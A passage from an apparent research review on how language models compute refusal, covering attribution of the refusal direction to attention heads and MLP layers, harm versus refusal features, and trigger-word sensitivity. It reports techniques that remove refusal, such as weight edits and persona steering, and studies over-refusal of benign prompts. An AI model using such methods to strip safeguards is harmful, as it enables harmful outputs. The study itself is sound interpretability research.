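The table shows what heads add but does not test whether refusal depends on them. Another experiment in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* erased the refusal direction from OLMo-3's stream at the output of layer 16, at every token position. On 100 harmful requests, refusals rose from 62 to 78. The erasure turned 33 answers into refusals and 17 refusals into answers, while erasing any of five random directions changed none. The direction at layer 16 therefore clearly influences the decision, but removing it there did not reduce refusal overall. Later layers can write the direction again after the erasure, which may partly explain this. When the researcher instead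 edited the model's weights to keep components from writing along the direction, refusal on the same set of requests fell from 57.5 percent to zero.

### Attention sublayers and MLP layers in four models

OLMo-3 is only one model, and it doesn't refuse very readily. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied four models using coarser components. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters). In each model they took a difference-in-means vector $r^*$ at the last prompt token, at the input of the layer where erasing the vector suppressed refusal most. That was layer 13 in Gemma, 14 in Phi, 19 in Qwen and 17 in Mistral. Between 27 and 39 components come before that point, counting the embedding, each attention sublayer and each MLP layer as one.

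For each component $c$ they computed $r_c$, the difference between its mean output on harmful and on harmless prompts, and projected it onto $r^*$:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r^*}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2}$$

Because the residual stream is a sum, the vectors $r_c$ of all the upstream components add up to $r^*$, and so

$$\sum_c \alpha_c = \frac{r^* \cdot r^*}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2} = 1$$

An $\alpha_c$ of 0.2 means the component supplies a fifth of the direction. The embedding supplies nothing, since the last template token is the same in every prompt. A component that writes equally on harmful and harmless prompts also has an $\alpha_c$ of zero, so $\alpha_c$ serves the same purpose as the control in the OLMo-3 study.

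Siu and colleagues selected a subset of components because erasing the direction from their outputs alone had most of the effect of erasing it from the residual stream. These components make up 28 to 48 percent of those upstream and account for 50 to 63 percent of $r^*$. The remaining 37 to 50 percent comes from the discarded components, each of which adds little. A large part of the vector therefore comes from components that hardly matter for the intervention.

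In all four models, attention sublayers make the largest single contributions, while MLP contributions are smaller and spread more evenly across layers. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2, one attention sublayer 7 to 10 layers before the layer where the researchers took the vector contributes more than many of the components closer to that layer. Siu and colleagues suggest that the components in between largely preserve what it wrote. The residual stream preserves earlier writes by default, so this needs no special mechanism.

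MLP layers and attention sublayers also behave differently on harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues compared the direction of each component's output with $r^*$ on harmful and harmless prompts. MLP layers generally wrote toward refusal in much the same way on both, a steady background level that the researchers call a tonic signal. Several attention sublayers wrote toward refusal on harmful prompts, but their output along $r^*$ dropped to around zero or below on harmless ones. This shift was clearest at layer 13 in Phi-4-mini and layers 11 and 18 in Qwen3-4B. On this account, the MLP layers keep some refusal signal in the residual stream at all times and attention adjusts it according to the request.

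This background signal may also explain an odd result in Qwen3-4B. MLP layers 12 and 14 have negative values of $\alpha_c$, which suggests that they write against the refusal direction. Yet when Siu and colleagues erased the direction from a set of components, the model answered a smaller share of harmful requests, by around 0.1, if either layer was left out of the set. The two layers may push toward refusal on every prompt, but less on harmful ones. For example, if a layer writes 3 units toward refusal on harmful requests and 4 on harmless ones, the difference of −1 gives it a negative $\alpha_c$, but erasing its write on a harmful request still removes 3 units of refusal signal.

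Siu and colleagues found that components differed in which coordinates of the stream they wrote to most strongly, and that these did not follow the largest coordinates of $r^*$. The components therefore do not all write the same vector, and the direction emerges when their outputs add up. In Llama 2, by contrast, the vectors of the six heads were similar enough for the researchers to average them, perhaps because the heads had all passed a test for the same effect at the same token.

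Despite the small shares of MLP layers, their outputs contain a usable difference between harmful and harmless requests. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a way to strengthen refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B by adding a refusal direction whenever a detector flagged the prompt. A direction estimated from the attention output worked, and one estimated from the MLP output was equally usable. At a template token, however, an MLP layer may only be transforming information that attention heads have already brought there.

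### Why the lists of writers differ

The experiments overlap less than their shared subject suggests, because each measured a different unit at a different place:

| Study | Models | Unit | Token position | Main writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 7B Chat | Heads | Opening bracket of the template marker after the request | Six heads in layers 5 to 10 |
| *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'* | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Heads | Full stop that ends the request | Eleven heads |
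| *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* | OLMo-3 7B Instruct | Heads and MLP layers | Template token before the assistant's turn | One strong head, many weaker ones, 38 percent from MLP layers |
| Siu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B, Mistral Small 3.2 | Attention sublayers and MLP layers | Last token of the prompt | A few attention sublayers, smaller MLP contributions |

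The studies agree that several components write the refusal direction and that attention contributes most. They also place these components in the first half of the network or around its middle, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The OLMo-3 study and Siu and colleagues measured contributions to a vector from the middle of the network, so their rankings could not include components in later layers. The Llama 2 experiment patched every layer and still found the signal at the bracket in layers 5 to 15.

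The token position measured can change which heads appear to write refusal. The bracket in Llama 2 comes several tokens before the end of the prompt, so later heads have to copy its signal forward before it can affect the first word of the reply. Attribution at the last token would identify those copying heads as writers of refusal, while patching at the bracket finds the heads that put the signal there. The six heads in Llama 2 and the strong attention sublayers of the 2026 models could therefore belong to successive steps of one process, or to different processes in different models. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measurements at every template token of the same model.

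The balance between attention and MLP layers also depends on the measure. The 38 percent for OLMo-3 is a share of the amount written at the token, which may include anything that MLP layers add on every prompt. Siu and colleagues measure only the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which removes any signal common to both and makes the MLP layers look less important. An attention sublayer sums the outputs of all its heads, so it is more likely than any single head to make a large contribution. Scores based on output words, like the refusal evidence of Weng and colleagues, can shift the balance toward late MLP layers.

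The refusal direction may also represent more than harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions that a model cannot answer, such as questions about something fictional. It used 213 groups of four closely matched prompts: an unsafe request, an unanswerable question, and a near-identical prompt for each that the model answers. In six models, the difference vectors for the two types of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A head that writes the refusal direction may therefore help a model to decline in general. The Llama 2, OLMo-3 and four-model studies contrasted only harmful requests with harmless ones, so their rankings cannot distinguish heads that respond to harm from heads that contribute to any kind of refusal.

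Only the Llama 2 study disabled its top heads to test whether refusal survived, and it chose those heads with a cutoff, without a full ranking. The OLMo-3 study ranked all the heads but did not run this test. Disabling OLMo-3's ten strongest heads, and then all 67, would show whether refusal depends on the strongest heads or whether the many weaker ones can sustain it alone.

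## What in the prompt makes these components write it?

Ranking the components that write the refusal direction does not show what in the request they respond to. To find out, some researchers have traced the direction back to the earlier features that raise it. Others have varied one property of the request at a time and measured how refusal changes.

### Early features that raise the signal

In 2025 Arditi and two new collaborators used gradients to trace the refusal direction back through Gemma 2 2B. They took the refusal direction from layer 15 at the last template token and defined the refusal signal $R$ as the projection of the residual stream onto it at that layer and token. They computed the gradient of $R$ with respect to the layer 5 activation at every token of the prompt. Each gradient shows which small change to that activation would raise $R$ the most.

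To make the gradient readable, they compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and many of these vectors, called features, respond to one recognizable topic. If feature $k$ has the vector $d_k$, its score is

$$g_k = \sum_{j} d_k \cdot \nabla_{x_j^{5}} R$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. A high score means that adding a little of the feature at layer 5 would strengthen the refusal signal ten layers later.

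The researchers wrote three prompts that Gemma answers but comes close to refusing. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top features included sexual content, sexual violence and domination. They included death and infectious disease for a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, and scams for a question about getting a client to pay. Adding one of these features to the prompt's activations made Gemma refuse and give a reason that fitted the feature, such as a warning about a dangerous pathogen for "infectious disease". Randomly chosen features had less effect on $R$. For the hugging prompt, the features with the most negative scores included social gestures and farewells, which fit an innocent reading of a hug.

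The score doesn't account for how active a feature is on the prompt. The result therefore shows that Gemma would refuse the hugging request if it represented the request as sexual, but not that it represented it that way to any degree. The researchers also picked the prompts by hand, expecting few interpretable features from prompts far from the border, so the prompts don't include plainly harmful requests.

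### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied plainly harmful requests in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer they kept the ten features closest to the refusal direction and ranked them with a fast approximation of activation patching. They repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and they called these refusal features. They called the features specific to some categories harm features.

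They then reversed the harm features, multiplying their activations by −3, and measured the refusal features at the template tokens, where those features are most active. The refusal features lost 48 percent of their activation in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Reversing 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by only 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama. The probability that the reply opened with "I", as in "I am sorry", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features. Harm features therefore help drive refusal features, although about half of the refusal features' activation remained.

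The search covered only features that already point roughly along the refusal direction, so it would miss a harm feature that points elsewhere and raises refusal through a later component. Multiplying by −3 also gives features negative values, which they do not normally take, and the 19 percent drop from random features in Llama suggests that some of the effect in that model comes from disrupting the model in general.

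### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Yeo and colleagues found both their harm features and their refusal features by searching around the refusal direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* instead looked for harmfulness at a different token. It compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which is part of the template. At each position it located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that the model answered. It then checked where the exceptions fell, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

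At the last token of the request, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled the harmful requests that it refused. At the last template token, the exceptions grouped by what the model did, so the same request resembled the harmless ones. The researchers found the harmfulness pattern at only one position near the end of the request, the last token. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, which fits the category-specific harm features and shared refusal features that Yeo and colleagues found.

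In Llama 2 the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. To tell them apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

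The cake example is ambiguous by itself because "No" is also a word of refusal, so pushing the model toward refusal would leave the answer unchanged even if the refusal direction also carried some harmfulness. The opposite case in the researchers' slides gives clearer evidence. On a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the direction simply meant "harmful", it should have strengthened "Certainly".

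These results suggest that the model represents harmfulness by the end of the request, and that attention heads then carry information from there to the template tokens. The attention patterns in OLMo-3 partly fit this order. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, five of the ten strongest writers attend most to the instruction token, the position from which the harm direction also comes. The strongest head gives it 73.5 percent of its attention. Four others attend mainly to other parts of the request, and one to the template. The information these heads read is only weakly aligned with the harm direction, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.26, so they appear to copy information about harm mixed with much else.

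Researchers disagree about how far apart the harm and refusal directions are. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found them nearly parallel, with cosines at 0.76 to 0.97 of the ceiling across models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. In that model, the change that accompanies refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are close in the middle layers and farthest apart in the late ones.

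Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of prompts, because the two directions are hard to separate when a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, the models complied with so few harmful requests in ordinary conversation that the refusal direction was hard to estimate. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.977 between the two directions in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and called the result close to tautological because the two contrasts overlapped.

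### Alarming words and harmful requests

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmful requests influenced refusal more than alarming words did, but the words alone could also cause it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separated the two with four sets of 120 prompts, harmful or benign, each with or without trigger words. The model refused every harmful prompt, even without trigger words. It also refused 59 percent of the benign prompts that contained them, although a probe trained to detect harm scored those prompts at only 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful prompts without trigger words. Because the model already refused every harmful prompt without trigger words, the experiment could not show whether adding them to a harmful request has any further effect.

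In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended an unrelated harm word to 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, and refusal rose by 10 to 49 percentage points depending on the model. In another test, with benign prompts, 98.6 percent of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user had asked for. The word had changed the apparent request, so the models were not reacting purely to vocabulary. But in benign prompts that the models refused, replacing one ordinary word with a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, even though the meaning stayed the same.

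Qwen3.5-4B turns many different harm words into roughly one signal by the last tokens before its reply. Zhang and colleagues tested this by crossing 96 prompts with 24 pairs of a harm word and a neutral word. At the harm word's own token, 70 to 88 percent of the change in the activations was specific to that word. At the last tokens before the reply, a component common to all the words was larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 onward. For 21 of the 24 words, the average change had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.96 with this common component.

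Attention's direct contribution to this conversion was surprisingly small. The final tokens attended no more to a harm word than to its neutral partner. Late MLP layers wrote 73 percent of the change at those tokens, while attention heads reading the word directly wrote 1 percent. Attention must still have brought the information to those tokens, perhaps through other tokens or as a small signal that the MLP layers amplified. This result is for a late layer, whereas the studies that found attention to be the main writer measured the middle of the network.

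Safety training may be one source of the sensitivity to wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and called the remaining wording refusal triggers. Benign requests the models wrongly refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than benign requests they accepted did. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a component may respond to phrasing that merely accompanied harm in training.

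### Swapping moral content in OLMo-3

Even if harm matters most, the refusal signal could depend on one narrow harm cue or on everything the model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested these possibilities in OLMo-3 7B with 42 pairs of closely matched requests. In a typical pair, the user asks for help embezzling from an employer in one request and for help managing the employer's money honestly in the other.

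The test is a form of activation patching called interchange. Reblitz-Richardson replaced the activations from one request with those from its partner at the heads that write to the template token before the assistant's turn. Reblitz-Richardson then projected the activation at that token onto the refusal direction and onto a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. The second projection shows whether the moral content in the swap was available at that token.

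The next step was to restrict the swap to a limited set of moral directions. These came from comparing morally loaded texts with neutral ones, ranked by how much of the variation between the two they explain. With $k$ directions, the transfer for an outcome $r$ is

$$T_r(k) = \frac{\text{change in } r \text{ when only the top } k \text{ moral directions are swapped}}{\text{change in } r \text{ when everything is swapped}}$$

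If both outcomes depended on the same moral content, their transfers should rise together as $k$ grows. They did not:

| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Refusal stopped rising after three directions were swapped, while moral judgment kept responding to more of the content. Swapping random directions had almost no effect on either. Swapping a single harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, which differs from the final value of 0.24 by less than the tolerance of 0.10 that Reblitz-Richardson set in advance. The harm direction can have at least as much effect as sixteen moral directions because much of it lies outside them. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that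 refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow perception of harm and makes little use of the model's broader moral representation.

The positive half of this conclusion is weaker than the negative half, because swapping the harm direction reproduces only a third of the full effect (a transfer of 0.33). Most of what changes the refusal signal between two matched requests therefore lies outside both the moral directions and the single harm direction. Harm may need more than one direction to describe, or the heads may respond to some other difference within the pairs.

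The gap between judgment and refusal is also uncertain. On all 42 pairs, the estimated gap was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would resolve it. The changes in the refusal signal were also small. In the original 23 pairs, swapping the harm direction moved the signal by 0.026, barely above the smallest change the test could reliably detect, 0.024.

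The test also measures an internal signal rather than refusals in text. OLMo-3 rarely refuses requests whose harm lies in the user's intent (only about 17 percent of the most severe ones), so a behavioral version of the test had little to measure. In the erasure experiment from the previous section, however, refusals rose from 62 to 74 out of 100 when Reblitz-Richardson erased the moral-judgment direction instead of the refusal direction. This could mean that moral judgment feeds into refusal after all, or that the erased direction lies close to the components that decide on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson does not settle which explanation is right.

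### The same question in three other models

Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3 with three other chat models, and only one of them clearly resembles it:

| Model | Method | Result | What refusal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Interchange, 42 pairs | Refusal 0.24, judgment 0.66, single harm direction 0.33 | Mainly a harm cue |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Interchange at layer 12 | Refusal 0.85, judgment 0.79, single harm direction 0.59 | Broad moral content |
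| Qwen2.5 7B | Interchange, 19 pairs | Refusal 0.54, single harm direction 0.38 | More than one harm cue, otherwise unresolved |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Cosine similarity only | 0.49 with harm, 0.13 with moral content excluding harm | Harm, by correlation |

In Llama 3.1, the moral directions carry refusal about as well as they carry moral judgment, but this depends on the layer. At layer 16, adding harmful content to a request still raised the refusal signal, but removing harmful content no longer lowered it coherently. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that Llama settles on a refusal before that layer, and therefore measured both models at layer 12, one of a range of suitable layers.

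Qwen2.5 lies between the two. Its gap between judgment and refusal is 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, so 19 pairs are too few to tell whether it resembles Llama. The GPT-OSS result comes from comparing directions, without an intervention, so it does not show what causes refusal.

In a model that writes out reasoning before it answers, such as GPT-OSS, both the user's request and the model's own reasoning can drive refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that described a benign request as harmful, GPT-OSS refused in 7 of 7 cases. Reasoning that described a harmful request as acceptable turned 6 of 10 refusals into answers, and 5 of 10 in a repeat.

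The four models differ in developer, size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison why Llama uses broader moral content. The comparison does show that the OLMo-3 findings don't hold for all chat models.

### Persona

A prompt can also set up a persona, for example through a system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) derived a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to comply with instructions to do the opposite. Adding this direction at layer 20 on 313 harmful prompts reduced refusal from 97.4 to 1.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0 to 31.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. However, 56 percent of Llama's replies were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text, so the drop in refusal was not all compliance. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions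 was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction does more than cancel the refusal direction.

Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 left Llama's refusal rate at only 2.6 percent, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 restored refusal to 65.5 percent. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal in late layers but leaves its computation intact.

The experiment could not have detected an effect on writers in the first half of the network, because a vector added at layer 20 cannot change what earlier layers have already computed from the prompt. Whether a persona in the prompt changes what those heads write remains untested. In Zhong and Li's most striking control, removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusal in Llama to 96.8 percent, but this undoes the addition in the same layer. Removing it at layer 22 is a more informative test,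 and it restored refusal to 85.9 percent, while removing a random direction there left refusal at 1.6 percent. A model can therefore write the refusal signal in response to a prompt and still not refuse, if something in the later layers keeps the signal from reaching the reply.

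## Which later components turn the direction into refusal text?

The refusal signal is a vector that builds up around the middle of the network. For the model to refuse, later layers have to turn this vector into high scores for words such as "I" and "cannot". Researchers have studied this stage by adding the refusal vector and tracing its effects through the later layers, and by following the scores of refusal words from layer to layer.

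### What later heads and MLP layers take from the vector

Cheng and colleagues compared a steered run with an unsteered run on the same text. The runs are identical up to the layer where the researchers add the vector, so every later difference comes from it. They scored each connection between one component's output and a later component's input by how far it moved the model toward the steered reply, averaged over all the reply tokens on which the two runs disagreed. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, 8 to 11 percent of the connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the steering effect.

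An added vector can change where an attention head attends, through its queries and keys, or what it copies, through its values. Almost none of the strongest connections led to queries or keys. They led to values, to MLP layers and to the final comparison with the vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by blocking one route at a time while they steered:

| Blocked route | Average loss of steering effect |
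|---|---|
| Attention weights | 8.8% |
| Value vectors, including changes passed on by earlier layers | 64.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on value vectors | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP layers | 45.2% |

The routes overlap, so the losses do not add up to 100 percent. The loss from blocking the attention weights is small partly because Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every token, so a head picks it up wherever it attends. In an ordinary refusal, the signal is concentrated at certain tokens, and a head that attends elsewhere would miss it.

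Cheng and colleagues passed the vector through each head's OV circuit and compared the result with the vocabulary. In Gemma 2 2B, head 1 of layer 16 turned the vector into words close to "forbidden", whichever of three methods had produced it. One of the three vectors did not correspond to any meaningful words by itself, but the heads' outputs did. Head 6 of layer 17 did the opposite, removing harm-related words during steering. Later heads therefore help translate the vector into refusal vocabulary, though at least one opposes the change. Cheng and colleagues did not examine the MLP layers in the same detail.

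### Crediting each module with refusal words

Weng and colleagues used their refusal evidence score, $\mathrm{RES}$, to measure how much whole attention sublayers and MLP layers turn the direction into words. They computed the score from the residual stream at the last position before the reply, as if the network ended at the depth being measured. This kind of readout is called the logit lens.

$\mathrm{RES}$ compares the scores of eight refusal tokens, such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", with those of eight compliance tokens, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". It takes the log of the sum of exponentials over each list, which is close to the list's largest score, so $\mathrm{RES}$ is roughly the highest refusal-token score minus the highest compliance-token score.

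A module's refusal writing score (RWS) is the change in this evidence from before the module to after it. Suppose that on a harmful request the best refusal token scores 10 and the best compliance token 12 before an MLP layer, and 15 and 13 after it. The evidence rises from −2 to 2, so the layer's RWS is 4. If the evidence on a harmless request rises from −6 to −5, the RWS there is 1. The difference of 3 is the layer's harm-selective writing, $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$, which Weng and colleagues average over prompts.

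The output of one module is the input of the next, so the intermediate values cancel when the credits are added up. The starting embedding also cancels, because the last template token is the same in every prompt. With $A$ for a layer's attention sublayer and $M$ for its MLP layer, what remains is the gap in refusal evidence at the model's output:

$$\sum_{\ell}\left(\Delta\mathrm{RWS}_A^{\ell}+\Delta\mathrm{RWS}_M^{\ell}\right) = \overline{\mathrm{RES}}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathrm{RES}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

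The total therefore reflects the model's actual predictions, and the readout at intermediate layers affects only each module's share of it.

### MLP layers add most of the refusal evidence

Weng and colleagues applied the measure to 18 instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used JailbreakBench, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording. In every model, the MLP layers together added more harm-selective refusal evidence than the attention sublayers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the MLP layers contributed 12.32 and the attention sublayers −0.05.

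Attention's total contribution is small because its large contributions toward and away from refusal words mostly cancel. Across the models, attention's contributions away from refusal words totaled 1.20 times its contributions toward them, compared with 0.32 times for MLP layers. This fits the opposing head that Cheng and colleagues found in Gemma.

The MLP contributions were also more specific to refusal. MLP layers wrote 4.2 times as strongly toward refusal words as toward the median of the 16 control vocabularies, compared with 1.63 times for attention. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64 percent of the positive MLP writing. This concentration is much weaker in base models, which have not had safety training.

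Weng and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless requests using the output of a single module. In every model, probes on attention outputs were more accurate on average than probes on MLP outputs, with the largest gap in the early layers. They conclude that attention makes harm recognizable and that MLP layers convert this recognition into refusal.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found similar timing in 17 refusals that Qwen2.5 7B, a 28-layer model, generated. At the position where the model was about to produce "Sorry", that word was never the top-ranked token before layer 22. It ranked first in 14 of the 17 refusals at layer 22 and in all of them by layer 23. This analysis also relies on the logit lens and, according to the paper, does not identify the layer that causes the refusal.

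### Restoring the MLP outputs

To test whether the MLP layers depend on what attention supplies, Weng and colleagues used their two-stage intervention: they swapped attention outputs between a harmful and a harmless request, then repeated the swap while resetting a few later MLP layers to their original outputs. If $S$ is the final refusal evidence, the share of the shift that passes through those MLP layers is

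$$\frac{B}{T} = \frac{S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{swap + MLP reset}}}{S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

They used 100 pairs per model, and also reset an equal number of randomly chosen later MLP layers for comparison. These are the results with reasoning switched off:

| Model | Request that received the swap | Shift removed, selected MLP layers | Shift removed, random later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
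| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmful | 87% | 84% |

For harmful requests in Llama, the attention swap itself had no clear effect, so there was nothing to block.

The attention swap also changed the replies. Gemma 4 12B refused 14 of the 100 harmless requests normally, 58 after the swap and 16 after the MLP reset. Qwen3-8B refused 11, 39 and 14 in the same three conditions. The opposite swap had a smaller effect. Gemma answered 4 harmful requests normally, 22 after the swap and 5 after the reset, and Llama answered 8, 10 and 10.

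Resetting any set of later components might undo some of the shift, so Weng and colleagues also reset attention sublayers at the same depths, using 50 request pairs that they had not used to choose the layers. MLP resets removed 27 percent of the shift in Llama, 79 percent in Qwen3 and 83 percent in Gemma. Attention resets removed 19 percent in Gemma and made the shift larger in the other two models. The MLP figure for Llama is lower than in the table because this version of the test reset only two of Llama's layers.

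In Qwen3.5 9B, however, the MLP reset removed only 19 and 11 percent of the shift in the two directions. The attention swap also hardly changed that model's replies, so its pathway may be organized differently.

The choice of MLP layers also limits the conclusion. Weng and colleagues chose the earliest sustained run of refusal-writing MLP layers after the swapped attention layers. These were layers 14 to 18 of 32 in Llama, 21 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3 and 32 to 35 of 48 in Gemma. All of them come before the last quarter of the network, where most of the refusal evidence appears. In Qwen3 the random set happened to fall in the last quarter, and resetting it removed less than half as much of the shift as resetting the chosen layers. The experiment therefore shows that MLP layers carry much of attention's effect, but the layers that matter most for this are not necessarily those with the largest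 credit for refusal words.

The comparison with random layers is harder to interpret in the other two models. In Llama, three of the five random layers were also in the selected set. In Gemma, the random layers did almost as well as the selected ones, so the effect seems to be spread over many MLP layers.

### Why attention leads in other studies

Siu and colleagues found that attention sublayers made the largest single contributions to the refusal direction in the four models they studied. Weng and colleagues found that MLP layers contributed more than attention in 18 models, including two of those four, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement.

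The studies use different measures of a component's contribution. Siu and colleagues measured how much each component adds to a vector in the middle of the network, at layer 13 in Gemma and layer 19 in Qwen3-4B, so their ranking cannot include the late MLP layers. Weng and colleagues measured changes in the scores of output words at every layer.

A middle-layer head that writes the refusal direction can therefore get a large share on Siu and colleagues' measure but almost no credit on Weng and colleagues'. On the second measure, the credit goes to the late MLP layer that reads the direction and raises the score of "cannot", although that layer would have done nothing without the head.

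The two studies also differ in that Siu and colleagues compare individual components, while Weng and colleagues add up contributions across all layers. Many small MLP contributions can add up to more than a few large attention contributions that partly cancel, so attention can rank above MLPs in the first comparison but below them in the second.

Measurements closer to the middle fit this explanation. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, MLP layers supplied 38 percent of the refusal direction in OLMo-3 at layer 16 of 32. Son and colleagues found that attention heads and late MLP layers both contributed to directions for refusing unsafe and unanswerable questions. The MLP effect was clearest in late layers for the component specific to unanswerable questions.

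The explanation still needs a direct test, because neither Siu and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues applied both measures to the same components. It also understates the role of attention in later layers. When Cheng and colleagues blocked the changes in what later heads copy, the steering effect fell by 64 percent. Heads after the middle of the network therefore help turn the vector into a refusal, even if their net attributed contribution to refusal words is near zero.

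### The token list and the early layers

A list of eight refusal words could bias the results toward modules that produce those words. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with three other lists. One contained only "I", the first token of a typical refusal in these models. The other two contained the three tokens and the eight tokens that best distinguished each model's refusals from its compliant replies, chosen from the first eight tokens of replies to a separate set of prompts. Some of these tokens, such as "illegal" and "instructions" in Qwen3-8B, are not typical opening words.

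With the original list included, this gave 12 combinations of model and list. MLP layers had a larger total than attention in 11 of them, and the final layer made the largest single MLP contribution in 11. Attention had the larger total only for Qwen3-8B with its eight-token list, where it added 7.73 and the MLP layers 7.16. The result is fairly robust to the choice of words, but all four lists contain "I", so the test does not show what happens without it.

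The logit lens itself is a more serious problem in early layers, because it assumes that a vector in the middle of the network represents words the same way the final vector does. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), many studies have found that it fails to decode early layers, which makes its top-ranked tokens there hard to trust. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared it with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, in a 12-layer model. At the fourth layer, the logit lens predicted the next token correctly 5.0 percent of the time, against 11.7 percent for the tuned lens. At the eighth layer the figures were 17.0 and 24.6 percent, and at the last layer both were 39.0 percent.

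If an early layer writes refusal evidence in a form that the raw readout misses, Weng and colleagues' measure assigns that evidence to whichever later layer makes it readable. Their alternative word lists do not address this problem, because every list uses the same raw readout. Part of the concentration of refusal evidence in late layers could therefore come from the method. The two-stage intervention is less exposed to the problem because it measures refusal evidence only at the output, where the readout is exact. However, the researchers used the intermediate scores to choose which layers to reset.

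MLP layers do most of their refusal writing near the end of the network in the usual chat format, but not in every format. Weng and colleagues replaced the chat template with a plain-text cue for a response in six of the models. The last quarter of the network then supplied between 15 and 79 percent of the positive MLP writing, with less than 25 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. In those three models, the layer that contributed most was about 60 percent of the way through the network.

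### How late layers shape the wording

Refusals also differ in phrasing, which late layers seem to influence separately from the decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used sparse-autoencoder features to study Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. At layer 9, the features most associated with harmful requests concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. At layer 31, they concerned apologies, regret and safety warnings.

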